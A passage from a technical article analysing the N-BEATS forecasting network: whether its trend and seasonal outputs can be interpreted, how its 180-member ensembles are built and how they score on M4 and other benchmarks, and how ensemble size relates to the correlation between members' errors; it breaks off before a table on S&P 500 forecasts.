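$$\hat y^{\text{season}}_k=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1\rfloor}\left[\theta_i\cos(2\pi i\,t_k)+\theta_{i+\lfloor H/2\rfloor}\sin(2\pi i\,t_k)\right]$$

The shapes are fixed, so training adjusts only the layers that compute the coefficients. The three blocks in a stack share all their weights, so the stack applies one small network three times, each time to what the previous pass left over. Oreshkin and colleagues found that this sharing helped the interpretable form on validation data, while the generic form did best without it. The trend layers are 256 units wide and the seasonal layers 2,048.

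The trend stack comes first and removes its estimate of the trend before the seasonal stack receives the input. A user can then see the trend and seasonal outputs separately, much as with older statistical methods that split a series into trend, season and remainder.

### What each form outputs for one series

Oreshkin and colleagues published the outputs of both forms for six M4 series. The table shows five of the 18 forecast months for series M19006, with values given as fractions of the highest actual value. The researchers divided the generic network's 30 blocks into two groups to compare them with the interpretable form's two stacks.

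| Month ahead | Actual | Trend | Seasonal | Interpretable total | Generic part 1 | Generic part 2 | Generic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.938 | −0.115 | 0.823 | 0.868 | −0.038 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.468 | 0.915 | −0.336 | 0.579 | 0.747 | −0.152 | 0.595 |
| 8 | 0.667 | 0.893 | −0.146 | 0.747 | 0.800 | −0.034 | 0.766 |
| 11 | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.047 | 0.880 |
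| 16 | 0.383 | 0.849 | −0.226 | 0.623 | 0.712 | −0.087 | 0.625 |

The two totals differ by at most 0.036 in each of the 18 months, but their parts are very different. In the interpretable form, the trend falls slowly throughout and the seasonal part contains both troughs. In the generic form, both parts dip in months 5 and 16 and recover in between, so neither can be called a trend or a season. The researchers' division of the blocks into two groups is also arbitrary, and a different division would give different curves.

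Other series split plausibly. For the quarterly series Q11588, the seasonal part is lowest in the first quarter of the forecast and highest in the third, and this order repeats the following year. For the daily series D404, which has no obvious cycle, the seasonal part never exceeds 0.0004.

But the monthly example also shows that the trend can misrepresent the level of the series. In a conventional decomposition, the seasonal part averages about zero over a full year, so the trend runs through the middle of the series. Here the seasonal part averages −0.15 over the first 12 months, so the trend averages 0.90 while the forecast averages only 0.75. Anyone who took the trend as the underlying level would put it much too high. The yearly series Y3974 also has a seasonal part, of up to 0.056, although yearly data cannot have a season within the year.

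### Why the split is not unique

The trend and seasonality stacks can both output a constant, so adding 0.15 to the trend everywhere and subtracting 0.15 from the seasonal part changes neither the forecast nor the training loss. Training may therefore divide the constant between the two stacks in any way.

The overlap goes well beyond the constant. For monthly data (H = 18), the seasonal formula contains a constant and waves that complete one to eight cycles in 18 months, which makes 17 independent patterns for 18 forecast values. Together they can reproduce any sequence of 18 values except for a component that alternates up and down every month. For example, the seasonal stack could reproduce a straight line from 0 to 17 over the 18 months to within 0.5 at every step. Every even horizon likewise has H − 1 patterns for H values.

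The results of a validation experiment that Oreshkin and colleagues ran for another purpose are consistent with this. A network with two seasonal blocks and no trend block had an sMAPE of 11.19, slightly worse than the 11.04 of a network with one block of each kind. With two trend blocks and no seasonal block, the sMAPE was 11.57. The seasonal blocks could evidently forecast trending series fairly well without a trend block.

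The waves also do not match the calendar for monthly data. Their periods are 18, 9, 6 months and so on, and none is 12 months. The forecast can still contain a yearly cycle, because the 17 patterns can combine into almost any shape over 18 months. The backcast is more restricted, since it has to repeat every 18 months. A pure 12-month wave is at the opposite point of its cycle 18 months later, so no pattern that repeats every 18 months can remove any of it from a 36-month window. Quarterly and hourly data avoid this problem because their horizons of 8 quarters and 48 hours hold a whole number of years or days.

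The formulas alone do not guarantee a sensible split, but the order of the stacks and the smaller trend network may still lead training towards one, as they seem to have done for the quarterly series.

### Tests of the trend and seasonal outputs

The trend and seasonal outputs add up exactly to the network's forecast, so they accurately describe its final step. There is little published evidence on whether they also match the real trend and seasonality of the data.

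Oreshkin and colleagues judged the outputs by looking at plots, where they saw that the trend output moved slowly and the seasonal output fluctuated regularly. But a low-degree polynomial is smooth whatever the data look like, so a smooth trend mostly confirms that the restriction works as designed. They also observed that the seasonal output was large when the series had a clear season, and that the trend output was small when the series had no clear trend. This is better evidence, though they illustrated it with only six series.

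Later models in the same family followed this approach. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) introduced NBEATSx, which adds outside variables to the network for forecasting tasks such as electricity prices. The paper evaluated the decomposition qualitatively, although it also found no significant trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Using Neural Fourier Transform* (2024) again presents plots of a gradual trend and a regular cycle.

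A stronger test uses artificial series, because the true trend and season of real data are unknown. *ETSformer* (2022), which introduced a forecaster based on exponential smoothing, trained its model on series generated from a known trend and seasonal pattern, then compared the model's components with the true ones. They matched closely. Autoformer, a rival model that also decomposes its forecasts, had a low squared error but separated the trend from the season poorly. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't guarantee accurate components. No comparable test of N-BEATS appears to have been published.

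### The ensemble recipe

All the top entries in M4 were ensembles, and Oreshkin and colleagues used one partly so that their results would be comparable. They varied three things between members:

- The training loss was sMAPE, MAPE or MASE.
- The lookback window was 2H, 3H, 4H, 5H, 6H or 7H.
- They trained each combination ten times from different random starting weights.

This gives 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 networks. The ensemble's forecast at each step is the median of their 180 values. In an earlier description of the recipe, each member also trains on a random 20% of the series and 75% of the points in its input.

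The best forecast depends on the loss. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. The forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is 100, and the same is true for sMAPE. Under MAPE the best forecast is 50, because the same error counts for more when the actual value is small. Members trained on MAPE therefore tend to forecast lower than the others, and repeating the training does not remove this difference. On the tourism collection, training on MAPE alone gave the best validation scores, so Oreshkin and colleagues dropped the other two losses.

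Changing the lookback window gives members different information. For monthly data, the shortest window covers 3 years and the longest 10½. For yearly data, the longest covers 42 years, which is longer than the average M4 yearly series, so zeros fill the missing places. A short window suits series whose behaviour has changed recently, while a long one includes a greater number of full seasonal cycles. Combining all six windows avoids choosing one for the whole collection.

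Even so, the members make very similar errors. Chatigny, Wang and colleagues, including Oreshkin, re-ran both forms on M4 with the original code in *Neural Forecasting at Scale* (2021). The correlation between members' absolute percentage errors on the test data averaged 0.85 for the generic ensemble and 0.89 for the interpretable one. Combining the two forms only lowered the average to 0.84.

### Does the mixed ensemble have 180 or 360 members?

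Each count of 180 networks covers one form at one data frequency. M4 has six frequencies, so the generic ensemble needs 1,080 networks in all, as Chatigny and colleagues state. Only the 180 networks trained on a series' frequency contribute to its forecast.

The paper describes the mixed ensemble as containing all models from both forms, which implies 360 members per frequency. The released code supports this count. It has separate configurations for the two forms, and Oreshkin and colleagues state in the instructions that the default ten repeats produce "up to 180 models per experiment". The clearest confirmation is in the re-run by Chatigny and colleagues, who count 28,508,265,900 parameters in the generic ensemble, 42,288,737,310 in the interpretable one and 70,797,003,210 in the mixed one. The last number is exactly the sum of the other two, so their mixed ensemble contained both full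 sets.

The mixed ensemble therefore differs from the single-form ensembles in size as well as composition, but the size should hardly matter. If all members' errors are equally correlated at 0.85, the ensemble's error variance is 0.8508 of a single member's with 180 members and 0.8504 with 360. Any noticeable gain in accuracy is more likely to come from combining the two forms.

### Why restraining single networks hurt the ensemble

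Dropout and an L2 penalty, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, made individual N-BEATS networks more accurate but made the ensemble less accurate. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which favours small weights. Oreshkin and colleagues concluded that ensembling protects against overfitting much more effectively than either method.

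The bias-variance-covariance decomposition suggests why. Both techniques lower a network's variance between training runs but raise its bias, because they also stop it from fitting some real patterns. This trade-off can help a single network, but averaging 180 networks already removes most of that variance and none of the bias. The techniques may also make the members more alike, which would increase the covariance between them. Oreshkin and colleagues did not measure these quantities separately, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

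They did restrain the networks by keeping training short when data were scarce. The ensemble members for M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series trained on 15,000 batches of examples, while those for the yearly tourism series trained on only 30.

### What the median does to the interpretable form

A single interpretable network gives a trend and a seasonal part that add up to its forecast. An ensemble that takes the median does not. Suppose three members make these forecasts for one step:

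| Member | Trend | Seasonal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The ensemble's forecast is 6, but the median trend and the median seasonal part add up to 5, so the remaining 1 belongs to neither component. The mean trend and the mean seasonal part do add up to the mean forecast, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

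A user could instead take both components from the member whose total is the median, which is A here. Suppose that at the next step the trends are unchanged but the seasonal parts are 8, 1 and 1. The totals are then 9, 3 and 7, so the median comes from C. The displayed trend would jump from 1 to 6, although no member's trend changed.

The published example for M19006 almost certainly did not come from the median ensemble. Its two parts add up exactly at every step, and its trend follows a single cubic curve across all 18 months. A single network or a mean of several would produce this, but a median taken separately at each step generally would not. The readable plots therefore show different forecasts from those measured by the benchmark scores.

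Using the mean would keep the ensemble interpretable. Every interpretable member for a given horizon uses the same trend and seasonal basis functions, whatever its lookback window or loss, so the average of their trends is a polynomial of the same degree and the average of their seasonal parts is a sum of the same waves. The mean protects less well than the median against a badly trained member. A forecaster could reduce that risk by removing any failed network before averaging, and the trend and seasonal parts would still add up to the forecast.

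This works only for an ensemble of interpretable networks. Half the members of the mixed ensemble are generic and have no trend or seasonal output, so even its mean would contain a large part that can't be assigned to trend or seasonality.

Averaging can also hide disagreement about the components. If one member has a trend of 90 and a seasonal part of −10, and another has 75 and 5, both forecast 80. The averaged components are 82.5 and −2.5, and neither they nor the identical totals reveal that the two trends differ by 15. Shifting each member's seasonal part so that it averages zero over a year, and adding the difference to its trend, would remove disagreements about the level but not about the slope, which the seasonal waves can also imitate. The high error correlations that Chatigny and colleagues measured concern only the totals, and no published study appears to have compared the trend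 and seasonal outputs of N-BEATS across ensemble members.

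## What the N-BEATS ensembles scored on benchmark series

In 2019 the N-BEATS ensembles had lower average errors than the best earlier methods on M4, M3 and the tourism collection. Oreshkin and colleagues scored three ensembles on each dataset: the generic networks, the interpretable networks, and all of them together. Their tables contain no test score for a single network, so the gain from averaging has to be estimated from indirect evidence, which suggests roughly 3% to 8%.

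### The 2019 results

Oreshkin and colleagues also tested the ensembles on the hourly electricity use of 370 customers and the hourly occupancy of 963 freeway lanes around San Francisco. For these data, they measured error by normalised deviation (ND), the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute actual values. Lower scores are better throughout the table, and the last column gives the best rival score they listed.

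| Test data | Measure | Generic | Interpretable | Mixed | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | OWA | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| M3 | sMAPE | 12.47 | 12.43 | 12.37 | 12.71 |
| Tourism | MAPE | 18.47 | 18.97 | 18.52 | 19.35 |
| Electricity, from 1 September 2014 | ND | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.07 |
| Electricity, from 31 March 2014 | ND | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.112 |
| Electricity, last 7 days | ND | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.178 | 0.255 |
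| Traffic, from 15 June 2008 | ND | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| Traffic, from 14 January 2008 | ND | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Traffic, last 7 days | ND | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.187 |

Mixing the generic and interpretable forms of N-BEATS in one ensemble helped slightly on M4 and M3. The generic ensemble did better alone on tourism and electricity, and the choice hardly mattered on traffic.

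Whether the mixed ensemble beat both the generic and interpretable ensembles depended on how close those two were in accuracy. On M4 and M3, their scores differed by 0.3% or less, and the mixed ensemble beat both. On tourism, the interpretable ensemble's error was 2.7% higher than the generic one's, and on electricity it was 8% to 14% higher. The mixed ensemble scored between the two on both of these datasets, as expected in theory when half the members are clearly less accurate and all the errors are highly correlated.

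In every row, however, the mixed ensemble did at least as well as the average of the two forms' scores. Mixing was therefore a reasonable choice for a forecaster who did not know which form would do better.

The electricity and traffic results are weaker evidence than the rest. The generic ensemble's electricity error was 0.065 in one test period and 0.171 in another, a far bigger difference than any between the three ensembles. Earlier papers had used different test periods, and Oreshkin and colleagues tried to match them. They had to guess some of the dates missing from the traffic data, mostly public holidays.

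### M4 by frequency

The next table breaks down the M4 scores (OWA) by frequency. It includes smaller ensembles of 18 networks, which Oreshkin and colleagues trained for their experiments on the network's design.

| Series | Generic, 18 | Generic, 180 | Interpretable, 18 | Interpretable, 180 | Mixed | M4 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.778 |
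| Quarterly | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.847 |
| Monthly | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.836 |
| Weekly, daily and hourly | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.920 |
| All | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.821 |

The full-size interpretable ensemble scored better than the full-size generic one on yearly series and worse on all other series. The mixed ensemble matched the better of the two on yearly and quarterly series and beat it by 0.001 on monthly series.

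Much of the mixed ensemble's small overall advantage comes from not having to choose one form for all frequencies. This can be checked with sMAPE, which averages exactly across series. The generic ensemble scored 11.168 and the mixed ensemble 11.135. Using the interpretable ensemble for yearly series and the generic one for the rest would have scored 11.145, which is about two thirds of the mixed ensemble's improvement over the generic one. A forecaster would have had to know in advance to switch, though validation data might have suggested it.

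N-BEATS's lead over the M4 winner was also uneven. In OWA, it was 0.047 on quarterly series but only 0.017 on monthly ones, which make up nearly half the collection. Oreshkin and colleagues also compared the two systems' sMAPE on 31 subsets defined by frequency and subject, and report that N-BEATS was better by a statistically significant margin on 18. By their figures, it was also significantly worse on one subset, the 10,975 monthly microeconomic series, where its sMAPE was 0.34 points higher with a standard error of 0.03.

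The N-BEATS paper says that N-BEATS outperformed all other approaches on every subset of M4 it studied, but its breakdown by frequency includes only four rival entries. Chatigny and colleagues list another, the third-placed ProLogistica, which was a weighted ensemble of statistical methods. Its OWA on the weekly, daily and hourly series was 0.742, well below the 0.822 of the best N-BEATS ensemble (lower is better).

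On the yearly series of M3, an earlier model called LGT had a lower error than all three N-BEATS ensembles. Its sMAPE was 15.23, while the ensembles scored between 15.84 and 16.2.

### Replications

When Chatigny and colleagues retrained both forms on M4, they got nearly the same scores. They also tested the effect of dividing each series by its maximum, a change meant to let the networks later forecast series of very different sizes. Their other change was a "parallel" design that trains networks with different lookback windows together and shares most of the weights between them. The figures are OWA.

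| Version | Generic | Interpretable | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| Retrained | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Retrained, scaled series | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Parallel | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.796 |
| Parallel, scaled series | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.813 |

(Chatigny and colleagues also reprint the 2019 scores, but with the labels of the generic and interpretable ensembles exchanged.)

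The generic ensemble was ahead of the interpretable one by 0.001 in 2019 but behind it by 0.003 after retraining. The M4 results are therefore not good evidence that either form is more accurate.

The benefit of mixing was somewhat more consistent. The mixed ensemble beat the better of the two single-form ensembles by 0.002 or 0.003 in three of the five versions, tied with it in one and lost by 0.001 in another. These comparisons are fairly precise because the mixed ensemble contains the same networks as the two single-form ensembles, so a lucky training run helps both ensembles being compared. Still, the largest gain is less than 0.4%.

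Chatigny and colleagues also counted how often each method did well on individual series. The retrained mixed ensemble had a MASE below 1 on 55.9% of the M4 series, compared with 53.3% for the M4 winner and 43.3% for Naive 2. It predicted the direction of change correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the M4 winner, so the choice between these two systems matters much less for any one series than a reader might expect from the published rankings.

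In *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting*, Zeng, Hofer and colleagues (2021) trained 40 generic networks as a baseline for their own model and got an OWA of 0.814, which is worse than the 0.803 Oreshkin and colleagues got with only 18. Differences in how the two teams built and trained their networks evidently mattered more than the number of networks.

### Eighteen networks against 180

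Reducing the ensemble from 180 networks to 18 raised OWA from 0.797 to 0.803 for the generic form and from 0.798 to 0.800 for the interpretable form. Oreshkin and colleagues describe the generic form's loss of accuracy as less than 0.5%, but their scores give about 0.75%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the smallest loss consistent with the printed scores is 0.6%. The interpretable form's scores give a loss of 0.25%.

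Either way, the loss from using 18 members instead of 180 is small, and close to what theory predicts. If every pair of members' errors has a correlation of 0.85, the typical error should be about 0.4% higher with the smaller ensemble.

The test probably varied only the number of random seeds. The recipe has 18 combinations of training loss and lookback window, so the small ensemble most likely had one network per combination instead of ten. If so, we can't tell from the result whether 18 networks with a single loss and window would have done as well.

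The comparison also looks less reliable when the results are split by frequency. On yearly series, the larger ensemble was better by 1.4% for the generic form and 1.7% for the interpretable one. But 18 interpretable networks did better than 180 on quarterly, monthly and higher-frequency series. Adding networks of the same kinds should not make an ensemble worse on average, so the two experiments must have differed by chance or in some detail of training.

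Luck alone could explain most of the changes in the size test. When Chatigny and colleagues retrained all 180 interpretable networks, the OWA on quarterly series fell from 0.807 to 0.797, which is a larger change than most of those in the test. The improvement on yearly series is more believable because it appears in both forms, and both retrained ensembles also did better there than the ensembles of 18. Yearly series are, with a few exceptions, the shortest in M4. This may make the networks' forecasts less stable and averaging more helpful, but nobody has tested this explanation.

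The size test also suggests that the mixed ensemble's 0.002 improvement did not come from its larger size. If going from 18 members to 180 lowered OWA by 0.006, the correlation formula implies that going from 180 to 360 lowered it by only about 0.0003. Confirming this would require testing a mixed ensemble with 90 networks of each form.

### What a single network might have scored

There are three indirect ways to estimate the score of one N-BEATS network on M4, and each has a serious weakness.

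One estimate uses the average correlations that Chatigny and colleagues measured between members' errors, 0.85 for the generic ensemble and 0.89 for the interpretable one. Under the correlation formula, averaging M members multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{M}}$$

For an ensemble of 180 networks, the estimated ratio of the ensemble's OWA to a single network's is 0.922 for the generic form and 0.944 for the interpretable form. Dividing the ensembles' scores by these ratios gives about 0.864 and 0.846 for a single network, so averaging would have reduced OWA by 8% and 6%, respectively.

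But the formula uses the correlation between errors, and Chatigny and colleagues measured the correlation between the sizes of the errors, as absolute percentages. If errors were normally distributed and equally large on every series, a correlation of 0.85 between sizes would mean a correlation of about 0.94 between errors. Averaging would then gain only 3%, and a single generic network would score about 0.82. However, some series are much harder to forecast than others, which accounts for part of the correlation between sizes. The errors are therefore less correlated than 0.94, and the estimated gain is more than 3%. The formula also applies to squared errors and means, whereas OWA uses absolute errors and the ensembles use medians.

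Another estimate of the effect of averaging comes from comparing the generic ensemble with N-HiTS, a later relative of N-BEATS whose blocks work at different time scales. *TVNet* (2025) reports an OWA of 0.861 for N-HiTS on M4, apparently from one trained network. The generic ensemble scored 0.797, which is 7.4% lower. The gap is much wider on the weekly, daily and hourly series, where N-HiTS scored 1.040, worse than Naive 2, and the generic ensemble scored 0.822. However, N-HiTS has a different architecture and was trained under a different set-up, so averaging may explain only part of the gap.

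In *Persistence Initialization*, Haugsdal, Aune and Ruocco (2022) tried to replace large ensembles with one Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their network starts training by repeating the last value as its forecast, then learns corrections to it. One such network scored better than the M4 winner's 0.821, and the mean of nine came close to the 180-member N-BEATS ensemble.

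The generic N-BEATS ensemble's advantage over that Transformer is less than 3%. Haugsdal and colleagues already had N-BEATS's published results to aim for, and they chose their settings by hand, mainly on monthly data. Their result shows that a single well-designed network can come close to a large ensemble's accuracy, but not what one N-BEATS network would have scored.

| Single network | OWA | Reduction with 180 generic or interpretable N-BEATS networks |
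|---|---|---|
| Generic N-BEATS, estimated from correlations | 0.82 to 0.864 | 3% to 8% |
| Interpretable N-BEATS, estimated with r = 0.89 | 0.846 | 6% |
| N-HiTS, as reported in *TVNet* | 0.861 | 7% |
| Transformer by Haugsdal and colleagues | below 0.821 | under 3% |

The first three rows suggest that a single N-BEATS network would have roughly matched the M4 winner or done somewhat worse. The ensemble's published 3% lead over the winner probably depended on averaging.

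### How much was due to the architecture

Oreshkin and colleagues removed links between the blocks in experiments that give an idea of how much the network's design contributes. Every ensemble had 18 members, and the number of layers stayed fixed. The table gives the OWA on the M4 test set for both forms.

| Design | Generic | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Full N-BEATS | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Forecast taken from the last block only | 0.811 | 0.808 |
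| No subtraction, every block receives the original input | 0.822 | 0.821 |
| No subtraction, each block receives the previous backcast | 0.819 | 0.833 |
| Previous backcast as input and forecast from the last block only | 1.030 | 0.922 |

Removing the subtraction raised OWA by 2% to 4%. Changing both links raised it by 28% for the generic form and 15% for the interpretable form. Using ten times as many networks changed OWA by less than 1%.

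Averaging could not rescue the weakest generic design, whose 18 networks evidently had large errors in common.

In their 2020 follow-up, Oreshkin and colleagues took the median of 30 runs of DeepAR, a recurrent network developed at Amazon, and got an sMAPE of 12.25 on M4. The best purely statistical entry in the competition scored 11.99, and an ensemble of 18 interpretable N-BEATS networks scored 11.20. An ensemble of 30 networks can therefore do worse than a statistical method if the individual networks are not accurate enough.

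The links mattered mainly on quarterly and monthly series. On yearly series, the full interpretable design had the same score, 0.771, as the version with both links changed. In the size test, by contrast, adding members helped consistently only on yearly series.

These experiments probably overstate the architecture's contribution a little, because every variant used default settings that the researchers had chosen for the full design. A weaker variant might have caught up with separate tuning. The researchers also ran each comparison with just one ensemble, and retraining can change OWA by a few thousandths. This casts some doubt on the difference of 0.008 from using only the last block's forecast, but not on the larger effects.

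The architecture tests compare ensembles with other ensembles, while the estimates for averaging compare an ensemble with one network, so adding the two gains together would not give the advantage of N-BEATS. Oreshkin and colleagues did not report an experiment that trained every design both singly and in groups, which would show whether good links make averaging more or less useful.

### Limits of the comparison with M4 entrants

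The M4 entrants submitted forecasts before they could know the outcomes, whereas Oreshkin and colleagues developed N-BEATS after the competition, when the test values were public. They report choosing their settings on validation data, which is the correct procedure, but they tested ensemble size and the links between blocks on the M4 test set. Even researchers who follow the rules may keep an idea partly because it scored well on the test set.

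This is unlikely to explain the whole lead of 0.026 over the winner, because the test set contains 100,000 series and the same architecture also did well on M3 and tourism. But it could easily affect differences of 0.002 or 0.003, such as those between the generic, interpretable and mixed ensembles.

In a 2020 follow-up, Oreshkin and colleagues trained networks on M4 alone and applied them to the other collections without further training. The sMAPE on M3 was 12.44 and the MAPE on tourism was 18.82, both still better than the best rivals in the 2019 table. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the test values were also public, so this was not a blind test. Chatigny and colleagues note that N-BEATS was the core of the second-placed entry in M5, a later competition in which the outcomes were hidden from entrants.

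The M4 winner was also an ensemble. According to Haugsdal and colleagues, it combined forecasts at three levels: across six to nine independent models, across further models trained on subsets of the series, and across the last few stages of each training run. The gap between its 0.821 and the N-BEATS ensemble's 0.795 is therefore little evidence of which network would win if each team had submitted a single model.

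Ensembles that score well on M4 can forecast poorly on other data. Chatigny and colleagues applied their M4-trained ensembles, each with hundreds of members, to 321 financial series, including funds, stock indexes and exchange rates. On daily data, the generic ensemble had an OWA of 1.165, the interpretable one 1.222 and the mixed one 1.191, so all three were worse than repeating the last price. On monthly data, the mixed ensemble had 0.961, but a plain ARIMA model did better with 0.891. Prices like these are hard to forecast, and the networks had never trained on this collection.

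Even on tourism, the result of such a transfer depends heavily on how the networks were trained. Chatigny and colleagues list MAPEs from 19.04 to 23.43 for mixed ensembles trained on M4. The worst result came from networks designed for M4's 18-month horizon, which had to feed their own forecasts back in as inputs to cover tourism's 24 months. The best came from networks with the right horizon and longer training on older data. No change in ensemble size or composition in the 2019 experiments had as large an effect.

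### N-BEATS on benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

On M4, the 2019 ensembles still score better than many recent networks. *TVNet* reports an OWA of 0.832 for its own model and between 0.838 and 1.051 for the eleven others it lists. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), which compares the components of deep forecasting networks, reports a best average of about 0.87. These scores appear to come from single networks, so the comparison mostly shows how much an ensemble can gain on M4 and is poor evidence that the N-BEATS architecture itself is still ahead.

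N-BEATS did less well on GIFT-Eval, a broader benchmark of about 144,000 series from seven domains, at ten frequencies from seconds to years. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports an average rank of 8.22 for N-BEATS, where 1 is best, against rivals that included five statistical methods and seven other deep-learning models. Its rank by domain ranged from 6.50 to 9.20. The version tested was probably an ordinary trained network rather than the 180-member ensemble, which might have ranked higher.

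The leading models on GIFT-Eval are now pretrained ones, which forecast new series without further training. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the benchmark's series into eight structural categories and finds that one such model, TimesFM 3.0, ranks first in at least five of them. On short horizons, its error was 51% to 70% of the error from repeating the value from one season earlier. Combining forecasts remains useful with pretrained models. In *TimeCopilot* (2025), the median of three pretrained models' forecasts had the best overall score among the reproducible entries.

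## How many members an ensemble needs, and what they cost

The first few members of an ensemble bring most of the gain from averaging, but each further member takes about as much computation to train as the first. The number of members beyond which accuracy stops improving varies a great deal. In one experiment, the error was still falling at 320 networks, while in another, ten networks did barely better than one.

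Most of this variation comes from the correlation between the members' errors. A forecaster can turn the variance formula for equally accurate, unbiased members into a rule for choosing the size. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the typical error of M members, divided by the error that an unlimited number would have, is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1-r}{rM}}$$

| Correlation (r) | Largest possible cut in typical error | Members needed to come within 1% of the limit | Within 0.1% |
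|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 68% | 448 | 4,498 |
| 0.50 | 29% | 50 | 500 |
| 0.85 | 7.8% | 9 | 89 |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 3 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1 | 6 |

The more correlated the networks' errors are, the less an ensemble can gain and the fewer members it needs to get close to its limit. For N-BEATS on M4, the evidence suggests that the correlation r is between 0.85 and 0.94, so four to nine networks per frequency should bring the error within 1% of the limit. For a new data set, a forecaster can train a few networks, measure the correlation of their errors on validation data and then decide whether to train more.

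The rule assumes members of equal quality. When the candidates differ in accuracy, the choice of the next model matters more than the number already in the ensemble.

### Averages of different statistical methods

In *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler (1983) took simple averages of forecasts from statistical methods. As they averaged more methods, accuracy improved and depended less on which methods they had picked. The second effect matters to a forecaster who cannot tell in advance which methods are good.

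In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) ran a more exhaustive test of the same kind. They used 716 weekly series of voltage disturbances, such as flicker and harmonic distortion, from 27 sites on the German and Estonian transmission grids. They fitted eight models to 105 weeks of data and used each to forecast the next 52. Most were versions of exponential smoothing or ARIMA, some applied after removing the seasonal pattern. They then combined each of the 247 possible subsets of two to eight models in four ways, which made 988 ensembles.

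Both of the 1983 findings held up. Larger subsets had a lower average sMAPE, and the gap between the best and worst subsets of a given size narrowed. The best single model, an ARIMA model fitted to seasonally adjusted data, had an sMAPE of 18.22%. The best ensemble, the median of four models, had 17.68%, which is 3.0% lower. Domagk and colleagues give the improvement as 2.6%, but that is the difference between the two models' ratios to a seasonal benchmark. The ensemble's error was 8% below the 19.29% average of its four members.

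The 3.0% figure probably overstates the best ensemble's advantage, because the researchers used the test data to pick both winners, choosing the ensemble from 988 candidates and the single model from only eight. The 100th-ranked ensemble scored 18.19%, almost the same as the best single model, so most of the 988 probably did no better than that model. The best ensemble beat the best single model on 62% of individual series.

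Most of the 100 best ensembles had four or five members. This is weaker evidence for an ideal size than it seems, because 126 of the 247 possible ensembles have four or five members, while only one has eight. The larger ensembles also had to include weak models. The ensemble of all eight, for example, contains the Holt-Winters version of exponential smoothing, which scored 25.03% on its own. The winning ensemble consisted of the top four models, which included the seasonal benchmark and every model that beat it.

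### Networks that differ in their random seeds

With neural networks, a forecaster can produce any number of members by retraining one design. *Neural network ensemble operators for time series forecasting* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone, 2014) compared the mean, median and mode as ways of combining such networks. The mode was the most accurate, followed by the median, and the mean did relatively poorly.

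The mode is the value where the forecasts cluster most densely. To find it, the forecaster places a bell-shaped curve over each forecast, adds up the curves and takes the value where the sum is highest. Suppose seven networks forecast 96, 97, 98, 99, 108, 112 and 118. The mean is 104 and the median is 99. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, the mode is about 97.5, in the middle of the four lowest forecasts, and the other three have almost no influence on it.

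The result depends on the width of the curves. Very wide curves merge into one broad hump whose peak is close to the mean, while very narrow ones leave a separate peak at every forecast. The mode needs more members than the mean does, because two forecasts that lie far apart give two equally high peaks and no reason to prefer either. Kourentzes and colleagues' ranking is consistent with the earlier point that a few badly trained networks can spoil a mean, but it does not show that the mode would improve an ensemble of stable networks.

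Enlarging an N-BEATS ensemble soon brings little further gain in accuracy. Oreshkin and colleagues lost less than 1% of accuracy when they used 18 networks instead of 180. Chatigny and colleagues varied how many times they trained a network for every combination of loss and lookback window, and found that three or four repeats were enough for an accurate ensemble. With 18 combinations, that is 54 to 72 networks per frequency. If r is 0.85, the typical error with 54 networks should be only about 0.1% higher than with 180.

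The experiment by Estevez Moya and colleagues on chaotic series is at the opposite extreme, with error still falling at 320 networks, the largest size they tested. They built 250 ensembles at each of six sizes, from 10 to 320 networks, and measured the error five steps ahead. The median error of the 250 ensembles fell with each doubling in size, but by less than the 29% expected under the square-root rule for independent errors.

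Giving the rare, very inaccurate networks less weight lowered the error and made it vary less between ensembles. This supports Estevez Moya and colleagues' view that these networks slow the improvement from adding more members. But the weighted ensembles also improved more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. A small error shared by all the networks would also slow the improvement, and some sharing is likely because they all learned from the same data. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.01, going from 10 to 320 networks would divide the typical error by 2.9 instead of 5.7. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

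Gains this persistent are unlikely on business data, which are much noisier than the chaotic series.

### Ten networks on the S&P 500

Daily share prices are close to the other end of the scale, because almost all the error comes from events no model could have foreseen. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 share index. They used recurrent networks (RNNs), which read a series one step at a time, and LSTMs, a type of RNN with gates that control what it carries forward. For the best design of each type, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and averaged the ten forecasts for each of 966 test days.

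The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) in index points. The last column is an estimate from the correlation formula.

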